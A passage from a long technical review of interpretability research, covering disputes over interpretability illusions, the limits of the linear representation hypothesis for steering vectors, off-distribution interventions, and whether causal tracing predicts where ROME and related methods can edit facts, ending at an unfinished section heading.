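Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object to this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They don't dispute that the patch in the toy network works as described, and they agree that the effect will be common in MLPs, but they regard it as an ordinary fact about the geometry of activations. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, some of which later weights ignore, and a network's representations need not avoid those directions.

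Their argument about the choice of basis is a good one. Calling one unit "disconnected" and another "dormant" assumes that the three units are the right coordinates for describing the toy network. Suppose we describe the same activations with the diagonal and two other directions at right angles to it:

(1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6, (−1, 1, 1)/√3

In these coordinates the hidden state is (x/√2, −3x/√6, 0) and the output weights are (√2, 0, √3). The output is still x, but the diagonal now carries x, the second coordinate is disconnected and the third is dormant. Makelov and colleagues include this calculation in their own appendix. Wu and colleagues use another rotation, in which the network computes x − x + x. On their view, the diagonal holds one copy of x and the third unit holds another, and both descriptions are acceptable under causal abstraction.

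Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, but they think it is real in GPT-2. Making the MLP direction look normal in GPT-2 would require coordinates that mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, even though attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions.

They also consider whether the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the name order and cancel each other out. Patching one subspace would reveal this, but patching the whole MLP would miss it. They think this is unlikely, partly because strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly, and partly because it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating heads took part in the task. The experiment with random weights supports their view, because it shows that such a pair of subspaces can exist without training. Wu and colleagues don't discuss that experiment.

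One objection to the test for illusions is that it also classifies the third unit of the toy network as an illusion, though Makelov and colleagues accept that unit as the real carrier of x. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect. Patching from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along only the part that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only a fifth of the effect remains, and the test treats such a loss as the sign of an illusion.

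But that figure depends on the length of the vector. Because a patch uses its vector twice, once to measure and once to write, a vector shorter than one shrinks the effect twice over. Rescaled to length one, the connected part becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the same patch gives

(1, 0, 1) + (4/√5) · (0, 2, 1)/√5 = (1, 1.6, 1.8)

output = 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5

Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vectors. They say this would make the loss larger, but in this example rescaling removes it entirely.

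The correction doesn't rescue the test, though, because the disputed diagonal behaves in the same way:

| Direction | Output, whole direction | Output, connected part unscaled | Output, connected part at length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Diagonal of first and second units | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The toy network shows how the effect works, but it can't be used to settle the disagreement about it because it has only one output. The connected part of every direction therefore lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1), and patching along that line at full length simply overwrites the output. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so different directions can have different connected parts, and the test can distinguish between them.

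### How much a 4.2% flip rate matters

Wu and colleagues' main objection to the GPT-2 result is that the patch changed the answer only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. GPT-2 gets about 91% of these sentences right, and in their own work on a larger model, swaps produced the predicted answer about 85% of the time. They also point out that a large reduction in the logit difference can mean very little. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

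GPT-2 strongly favours the right name to begin with, however. Its average logit difference of about 3.5 corresponds to odds of roughly 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that difference would lower the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. That is a large shift for one direction in one component. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the name-order signal and three do most of the reading, so changing one component will rarely flip the answer.

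Wu and colleagues' own experiments support that reply. When they ran DAS on single heads in layer 8, no head flipped any answers. This was true even of heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the signal, and whose removal hurt the search most when it was run on all the heads together. Even together, those two scored below 20%. If a head can play an important role with a flip rate of zero, a rate of 4.2% is not enough to conclude that the MLP has no role.

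They have two further complaints:

- Makelov and colleagues partly relied on plots showing that the disconnected part of the MLP direction separates the two name orders better than the connected part does. Wu and colleagues reply that such plots show only correlations. This is fair, but the patching results don't depend on the plots.
- Makelov and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL on facts about the world, where patches along learned directions did change the answers. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues say, a direction trained like this may only have learned to return one particular answer. This is a serious weakness, and it makes the facts experiment much weaker evidence than the one on names.

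Although they disagree over terms, both groups conclude that the layer 8 MLP is not where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and flipped 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. A researcher would have chosen the right place from the flip rates alone, but could have mistaken a side effect for a mechanism by looking only at the logit difference in the MLP. Searching for 100 dimensions instead of one makes that mistake easier, because the MLP's scores rise to a 62% reduction in the logit difference and 13% of answers flipped.

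### One vector that steers four tasks

Steering vectors are open to a related doubt. Researchers often describe a steering vector as the model's "refusal direction" or "sentiment direction". This description rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Researchers who use the hypothesis usually also expect that adding two directions will combine their concepts and that making a vector longer will make its concept stronger.

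In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) reports an experiment against each idea, using common language models and steering goals. In one, Hewitt trained a single vector v to steer a model towards four different tasks, each at a different strength. Adding α₁v steers the model towards the first task alone, α₂v towards the second alone, and so on. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. Someone who tested v only at the strength for that task might mistakenly call it the negative-sentiment direction, although it steers the model towards different tasks at the other three strengths.

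In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, each of which steers the model well on a different task. Their sum steers the model on a third task unrelated to the first two.

It may seem odd that a longer arrow in the same direction should mean something else, but the neurons that read it can have thresholds. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose three such neurons read the strength a of the same direction, and a later layer combines them as

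ReLU(a − 1) − 2·ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

The result is zero up to a = 1, rises to 1 at a = 2, and is zero again from a = 3 onwards. Other neurons could respond to other ranges of a, so a single direction could trigger different behaviours at different strengths. A neuron can also activate only when two vectors are both present. This only illustrates how it could work, but transformers contain many non-linear neurons that a search could exploit.

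One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are strange because of how they were trained. Hewitt used gradient descent to make the desired responses more probable, with a penalty for changing the model's output too much. Vectors computed by averaging activation differences, or taken from a sparse autoencoder, might be closer to the model's own concepts.

Hewitt sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is itself an odd object, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better and reduce the quality of the text less. Hewitt accepts that some definition of naturalness may exclude these counterexamples, but argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should provide that definition and show that it excludes them.

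The request for a definition is reasonable, but the point about performance seems weaker. A vector can give better control without necessarily being closer to anything the model normally represents. It might steer better because it exploits routes that the model doesn't normally use. Hewitt also deliberately trained one vector for four tasks, whereas nobody selects an average-difference vector for sycophancy based on its effects at other strengths. The experiments show that steering can succeed without a linear concept, but separate tests are needed to find out whether ordinary steering vectors behave so strangely.

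### Testing the linear hypothesis directly

Earlier counterexamples were milder or came from less familiar networks. Engels and colleagues, whom Hewitt mentions, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring, which a linear probe can still read. Csordás and colleagues found representations of position layered like an onion, but in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. Hewitt's experiments challenge the habit of assuming linearity everywhere, but they don't rule out that some directions are linear in some contexts.

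In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested statistically whether a steering vector encodes its concept. If it does, decomposing the vector with a sparse autoencoder should reveal the autoencoder's feature for that concept. The test covered 950 concepts and four methods of making steering vectors, at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. The right feature appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

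This failure is striking, but it may not be due to the vectors. The test uses one autoencoder's features as the standard, and a vector could encode a concept that the autoencoder splits across dozens of features. The result does undermine the joint assumption that steering vectors capture concepts and that sparse autoencoders identify the same ones.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that when researchers work at a single layer, large families of different steering vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. In the toy network, for example, adding (0, 1, 0) to the hidden state raises the output by the same amount as adding (7, 1, 0), because the first unit has no effect, so no experiment on outputs could show which of the two is the "real" vector.

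Some researchers have proposed replacements for the hypothesis. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, notes that the same vector can work on one prompt and fail on another, which is puzzling if the concept has one global direction. Gao proposes a cylinder instead, in which some sectors around the central axis are sensitive to steering and others are not.

### Activations that no input produces

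In the toy network, every ordinary hidden state has the form (x, 0, x), so no input can produce the patched state (3, 2, 1), which makes it off-distribution. Swapping the third unit also produces an off-distribution state, (1, 0, 5), yet everyone accepts that swap as a fair test. Producing an off-distribution state is therefore not enough to discredit an intervention.

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish harmless divergence between altered and natural activations from misleading divergence. They first checked how common divergence is. For three popular methods (adding average differences, substituting an autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS), the altered activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other. Some published experiments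 multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

Swapping coordinates between activations can easily produce a point outside the region they came from. Suppose the activations for a class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from the origin. Grant and colleagues prove that repeated swaps will eventually produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

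They describe two kinds of harmless divergence. First, the altered activation may differ from a natural one only in directions that later layers ignore. For example, (1, 0, 5) and (5, 0, 5) have the same effect if later layers ignore the first coordinate. Second, the network may respond only to which side of a boundary an activation falls on. Suppose it uses only the sign of one variable, and that variable's size normally rises and falls with the size of another. A swap can then combine a small value of the first variable with a large value of the second. This pair never occurs naturally, but the output will still be correct.

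In the misleading cases, the altered activation switches on a pathway that is silent for natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built an example with the same average-difference recipe that researchers use for steering vectors. Four activations feed three ReLU units, and a positive total means class A:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Classes A and B each have two natural activations. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to the B activations should change their class to A.

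| Input | Activations h | Units u₁, u₂, u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Steering works in both cases. In case 1 it works only through the third unit, which no natural input activates, but in case 2 the same vector works through the first unit, which the network uses for class A. So whether the vector acts through the normal process may depend on the input.

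In the same example, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its total is 0, so the network doesn't classify it as class A. This gives some support to Hewitt's suspicion of averages.

An altered activation can also look harmless until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an extra signal from the context. When the vector is added to the activation for case 1 of B, the network outputs A if the signal is below 0.75 and C if it is above. With their weights, no natural input produces C unless the signal exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only weak signals would report a clean change from B to A and miss the side effect. Nobody can test every context to rule out such effects.

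### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to make DAS pay a price for unnatural activations. For each swap in training, they collect natural activations from inputs that already have the combination of values the swap is meant to create. They average these into a target, written h(target), and add a penalty that grows as the patched activation moves away from it:

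total loss = (loss for wrong answers) + ε · (distance from h(target))

The distance accounts for both length and angle, and ε sets its weight. In a Llama-based model, small values of ε brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the share of swaps that gave the predicted answer.

Another version applies the penalty only to the directions that matter for the answer. In a small artificial task with ten classes, it cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions found this way also worked better on classes from a different part of the task, which suggests they were closer to what the network uses.

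Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty discourages harmless divergence along with the misleading kind, and they have no reliable way to tell the two apart in a real model. Their example also shows a possible problem with the target. If the natural activations for class A fall into separate groups, the network may not treat their average as A.

### Possible, but how common?

Any one of these cases is enough to refute the inference from "the intervention worked" to "the model normally works this way". But the cases don't show how often that inference is wrong for published interventions.

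Makelov and colleagues argue that their effect should be widespread. Suppose an early component writes a feature to the residual stream, a later one reads it, and an MLP sits between them. The MLP takes the stream as input, so its neurons' activity will usually differ with the feature, including in dimensions that its output matrix maps to zero. That matrix can also write in any direction of the stream, so some pattern of neuron activity will produce the signal that the later component reads. The MLP therefore meets both conditions of the toy example, whatever it normally does.

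That is a good argument that such directions exist in many MLPs. How often researchers mistake them for real mechanisms also depends on where they search and what they check afterwards. Most steering vectors act on the residual stream, where a direction can't bypass the real signal in this way, although the examples from Hewitt and from Grant and colleagues show other ways researchers can be misled. Grant and colleagues found off-distribution activations in real models, but demonstrated misleading ones only in networks they had designed for the purpose.

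There is also evidence that the linear picture fits some behaviours better than others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the activation differences from individual training examples point in similar directions, and is unreliable when the behaviour has no coherent direction. Researchers can measure this agreement before steering. If it is low, the average difference may not represent any of the examples well, though even high agreement doesn't prove that the model uses the direction.

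## Where a fact is found and where it can be edited

Researchers can test whether finding a mechanism helps them control it by editing the facts a model has learned about the world. For example, a GPT model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successful method for changing such facts, based on the idea that researchers should edit the layer where a fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this idea one fact at a time and found that the method works almost equally well in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

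### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues locate facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gives the correct answer, and then restore one activation at a time from the normal run.

The tracing effect is the amount of probability that the restored activation brings back:

effect = p(Seattle | noised subject, activation restored) − p(Seattle | noised subject)

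In an example from Hase and colleagues, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so there is plenty to recover.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected.

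To check the role of the MLPs, they restored an activation while holding that token's MLP outputs at their noised values. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that these activations work through the MLPs above them. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead made no such difference.

They hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

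### ROME, a rank-one edit

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes a model's weights, so unlike a patch it lasts. It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. The neuron activations at the last token of the subject are a key k, and the output Wk is the value that the MLP looks up with that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researcher does the following:

1. Compute k for "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name.
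2. Use gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that the key k now gives v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C describes how keys usually vary, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. For some other key q, the output changes by

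(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is close to zero if q has little in common with k, so the edit should leave most other facts unchanged. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false facts that they compiled. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the right answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer also reached 100% on the original prompts, but scored only 40.4% on similar subjects.

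Edits generalized best to reworded prompts when they were made at the subject's last token, around layer 18, close to the location identified by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But the second step uses gradient descent to find any vector that makes the model produce "Paris", whether or not the chosen layer originally stored "Seattle".

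### One fact at a time

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. The averages can agree even if tracing is no guide to where any particular fact is easiest to edit. Hase and colleagues therefore took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and then edited it separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success by how far the new answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise:

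rewrite score = (p after edit − p before edit) / (1 − p before edit)

ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9. Tracing placed many facts outside that range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last.

Tracing was a poor guide to where a fact could be edited. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

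The 94.7% must mostly reflect how badly edits work in the last layer, since average scores were above 96% in every other layer. Those high scores also left little variation for tracing to explain, so the test could have missed a real relationship. But the result held when Hase and colleagues used other measures of success, including scores for reworded prompts and similar subjects. It also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

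### Five editing problems

Tracing might be a poor guide to inserting a false fact but a good guide to some other kind of edit. Hase and colleagues tried five editing problems, some closer to what tracing measures. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which GPT-J should complete with "Spain".

| Problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
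| Error Injection | Normal | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Make the answer from the noised run more probable |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact Forcing | Noised | Make "Spain" more probable |

They tried each with ROME, with MEMIT (which spreads its edit over several layers), and with fine-tuning of one or five layers. Averaged over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance. This left far more unexplained than in the first experiment, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was almost no help even for erasing a fact, where one would expect the fact's location to matter most.

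Tracing partly succeeded only for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it explained about 3% more of the variance. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noised prompt, because results on the other editing problems rule out the choice of answer and the direction of the change as causes. Fact Forcing has little practical use, since nobody needs to edit a model's answers to noised prompts. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

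### Why edits work in the "wrong" layer

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding which activations carry a fact during a run, as tracing does, is a different problem from finding where a change of weights will best alter the model's output. Information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what five or ten others have contributed. They summarise this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

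This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, but it is puzzling if later layers need to receive information in a particular order. Meng and colleagues cited a finding that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model. Hase and colleagues leave the question open.

Alternatively, tracing may not find where the model stores a fact. Zhang and Nanda give some reason to suspect this, since the peak in GPT-2 XL no longer stood out when they swapped in another subject instead of adding noise. Hase and colleagues' check with zeroed activations makes it less likely that noise alone is the problem, but zeroing can also push a model off-distribution. A better localization method might predict edit success even though these two did not.

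Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the last token of the subject, which is also where ROME works best on average. They studied short English prompts, simple facts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and warn that results may differ for other kinds of knowledge, larger models and other methods. They also think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point.

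Makelov and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation of why edits succeed in so many layers. Let u be an MLP's neuron activations at the end of "Eiffel Tower", and u′ its activations at the end of "Colosseum". Patching from the Colosseum run along a direction d, of length one, changes the MLP's output by

((u′ − u) · d) Wd

A rank-one edit adds a matrix abᵀ to W, which changes the output for u by a(b · u). We can make the two changes equal by choosing

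a = ((u′ − u) · d) Wd, and any b for which b · u = 1

Choosing b = C⁻¹u / (uᵀC⁻¹u) disturbs other inputs least and gives ROME's formula with u as the key. So for any patch along one direction of an MLP's neurons, there is a ROME edit that has the same effect at the patched token, even if the patch works only by activating a dormant pathway.

A weight edit applies at every token, not just the patched one, so it might still behave differently from the patch. Makelov and colleagues compared the two on pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL and found negligible differences. They also started from ROME edits and found that, in layers 20 to 35, they could closely imitate each edit by changing the neuron activations along a single direction. When they kept only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

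They had already argued that such directions should exist in most MLPs between two communicating components. If so, ROME should succeed in many layers, whether or not those layers store the fact. This prediction fits Hase and colleagues' results well, although most of those results came from GPT-J. The imitation also worked best in layers beyond those where tracing and editing peak in GPT-2 XL, so it is weaker evidence about edits made at the peak.

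Makelov and colleagues don't regard a dormant pathway as a fault in an edit, because an edit is meant to change the model. But the edit's success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

### What the edit changes

A high rewrite score may not show that the edit replaced one fact with another. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes an edit to make English the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited models also answered "English" with high confidence to the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Their outputs changed little when the models were instead edited with the statement that her mother language was not English.

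The edit may therefore have taught the models to produce "English" after her name, whatever the sentence says. Such a crude association doesn't need to replace anything the models have stored, which would make it less surprising that so many layers can hold it. In that case, Hase and colleagues may have measured how easily an edit can force an answer, rather than how easily it can revise a belief.

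Later work on editing relies less on tracing to choose which layers to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Tracing located facts in the same place as in ordinary models, the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, though less sharply. Edits also worked best at that token, but they succeeded across a broad range of layers, and the best range only partly overlapped with the one from tracing. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers by testing edits at different layers.

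Knowing the order in which the model writes an answer was more useful to Park and Jo for controlling its output than knowing where it stores a fact. Their edits failed more often as the new answer grew longer, because they had optimised the edits for a completely blank answer, but the model also has to continue from partly filled ones. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation restored much of the lost performance.

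Layers may also be too coarse a unit for choosing where to edit. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead. On one set of counterfactual edits, its method had the best success rate of the locate-then-edit methods compared, and the best results on related and unrelated facts, with some loss of fluency. Hase and colleagues compared whole layers, so this result is compatible with theirs, but it is a reason not to extend their conclusion to every kind of localization.

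### Random attention heads that work as well

The same question arises for activation steering. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examined a well-known method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones and picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds to each chosen head's output the average difference between that head's outputs for true and false answers.

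In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, editing the selected heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones. Wang and Veitch repeated the random choice 16 times, and the advantage of the selected heads was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the average differences with the best intervention they could find. For each chosen head, they trained a vector and a rule for how strongly to apply it, to make true answers more probable than false ones. With this method, intervening on the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. In many cases, intervening on the same random heads that had failed before worked about as well too. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the fine-tuned model, and none of those five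 had an accurate probe.

They suspect that the first comparison was biased because it used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors. In heads where a probe can barely distinguish true answers from false ones, the average difference between their activations will also be noisy, so steering those heads is bound to look weak.

A trained intervention may be too powerful for this test. If training can produce truthful behaviour through almost any head, its success at random heads doesn't show that the selected heads are unimportant to the unaltered model. They could still encode truthfulness, and they did retain a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. But if training is that powerful, Wang and Veitch are right on their main point, that successful control at a location is little or no evidence that the model represents the behaviour there.

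How clearly a layer separates two kinds of input is also an unreliable guide to where to edit. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) found in two models that swapping activations between two classes of prompt had the largest effect at different layers from those that separated the classes most clearly.

### Choosing heads by their causal effect

The most encouraging evidence for localization comes from Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. Their method chooses attention heads by their effect on a whole written answer:

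1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as asking for prose or for verse, and save the model's answers to both.
2. Run the model on the prose prompt, but patch in one head's activation from the verse prompt.
3. Score the head by how far the patched model favours the saved verse answer over the prose one:

score = log p(verse answer | prose prompt, head patched) − log p(prose answer | prose prompt, head patched)

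4. Rank the heads and steer the highest-scoring few percent together.

They tried this on refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. Another language model judged the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it got top marks for showing the intended behaviour, staying on topic and being fluent. Steering heads chosen by patching succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 34% for heads chosen by probes and 27% for random heads. These averages include settings that steered every head, where the method of selection can't matter, so they probably understate how much the method matters. With well-chosen settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one combination of model and task.

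But probes did much better than patching (0.45 against 0.20) when they steered Qwen towards verse by overwriting activations with their average. A second causal method, which scores heads by switching them off, averaged only 0.26, slightly worse than choosing heads at random. Switching a head off tests whether it is necessary, while patching and steering both put in a new activation, so it makes sense that patching is the better guide to where to steer. Fact Forcing may have been Hase and colleagues' one partial success for a similar reason, since it was the editing problem most like tracing.

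Location seems to matter less when an intervention has more freedom to adapt to it. When the researchers steered by adding average differences, at least one of their causal methods significantly beat the probes or random heads in 94% of comparisons. When they trained the intervention instead, this fell to 44%. Wang and Veitch's results show the same pattern, and ROME also optimises the vector it writes.

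For some goals, the choice of heads hardly matters. Steering a random 3% of the heads reduced sycophancy with 100% success on the original prompts. On some models and tasks, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues got equivalent control by steering all the heads. Verse depended on far fewer heads, so selection was more useful for that goal.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe their results as stronger than those of Hase and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in almost every way. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues temporarily steered attention heads to change style and attitude, while Hase and colleagues permanently edited MLP weights to change facts. Steering success also dropped on new kinds of prompts, to between 10% and 30% for sycophancy. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues hope localization will matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once, which is plausible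 but untested.

### Patching weights instead of activations

Activation patching can show that a head matters during a run, but the head may only pass on something that earlier components computed. An editor who wants to change the source needs to know which weights produce it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, look for those weights by comparing a base model with a version of it trained to follow instructions. They keep the prompt fixed, copy the weights of one head or neuron from the trained model into the base model, and measure how much of the difference this restores:

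effect = (F(base with copied weights) − F(base)) / (F(trained) − F(base))

F measures how closely the model's activation at a chosen layer matches the direction associated with an instruction, such as to write in capital letters. For comparison, activations were also copied between the two models in the same way.

The two methods picked out largely different components. On the capital-letters task in Llama 3.2 3B, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly identified MLP neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but copying their weights into the base model restored little. The early neurons did better on both tests. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons produce the signal and the heads collect and route it. They support this by tracing back from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the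 neurons that supply them. On average, weight patching had independently found about 35% of these neurons.

This distinction matters for control. When Sun and colleagues copied only the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model, those chosen by weight patching consistently recovered more instruction-following than those chosen by activation patching. Unlike ROME, this experiment didn't optimise the inserted weights for their new location, so the result fits the pattern that location matters more when an intervention can't adapt to it.

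They also used the scores to merge models specialised in code, mathematics and instructions, giving each specialist more influence over the components where its weights mattered most. The merged models had the best average score in three of four combinations, with most of the gain coming from instruction-following. With all three specialists, the merged model averaged 37.8 across six benchmarks, against 37.0 for the best rival, but the rival scored higher on four of them. These comparisons were with other merging recipes. Running the same recipe with shuffled scores would show more directly how much the localization contributed.

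Weight patching needs two versions of the same model, and it finds where training made them differ. It may miss parts that the ability depends on but that the base model already had, because those are the same in both versions. Sun and colleagues also studied only the six types of instruction for which they could extract a reliable direction, so the method has not yet been shown to work on behaviours that are harder to capture in a single vector.

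## Swapping activations between reasoning problems

Wang and Veitch could make a model truthful through randomly chosen attention heads because they trained each intervention to have that effect. Swapping activations between two problems gives the experimenter less freedom, since the inserted activation comes from the same model's run on another problem and, in the simplest swaps, is not optimised. The experimenter also has to predict the answer the swap should produce.

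### Naming the answer in advance

Almost any large disturbance in the middle of a calculation can change the result, but it is unlikely to keep producing the wrong result the experimenter predicted.

Suppose a model computes (2 + 3) × 4, which is 20, and we patch in an activation from its run on (1 + 6) × 5, which is 35. If the activation holds the sum in brackets, the model should now compute 7 × 4 and answer 28, but if it holds the final answer, the model should answer 35. An answer of 28 is better evidence of reasoning, because it is the answer to neither problem and the model can only reach it by continuing the calculation with the new value. In many experiments the two predictions are the same, so a successful swap can't show whether the activation held an intermediate result or the final answer.

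Wu and colleagues had an early success with this kind of test in 2023. They asked Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, whether an amount of money lay between two limits. They proposed that the model checks each limit separately and then combines the results. Swapping the activations they had matched to these checks succeeded about 85% of the time, the figure they later cited against Makelov and colleagues. Researchers had usually tested causal abstraction on much smaller networks. But the only answers were yes and no, and Wu and colleagues found the activations with a form of DAS, so the result shares that method's weaknesses.

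How often a model gives the predicted answer without a swap also matters. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three small models to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions about facts and rules. They then replaced the activation of one word in a rule, so that "All blue things are nice" should work like "All blue things are great". For "if-then" rules, GPT-2 Small gave the predicted answer about 50% of the time when the swap was in the first layer, but only about 5% by layer 6. For "all" rules, all three models gave it about 40% of the time or more in every layer. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the models keep returning to "all" rules throughout the computation.

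No later step uses the last layer's output at an earlier word, so swapping it can't affect the answer. If the score is still about 40% in that layer, a simpler explanation is that the models probably give the predicted answer about that often without a swap.

### Moving the best move between boards

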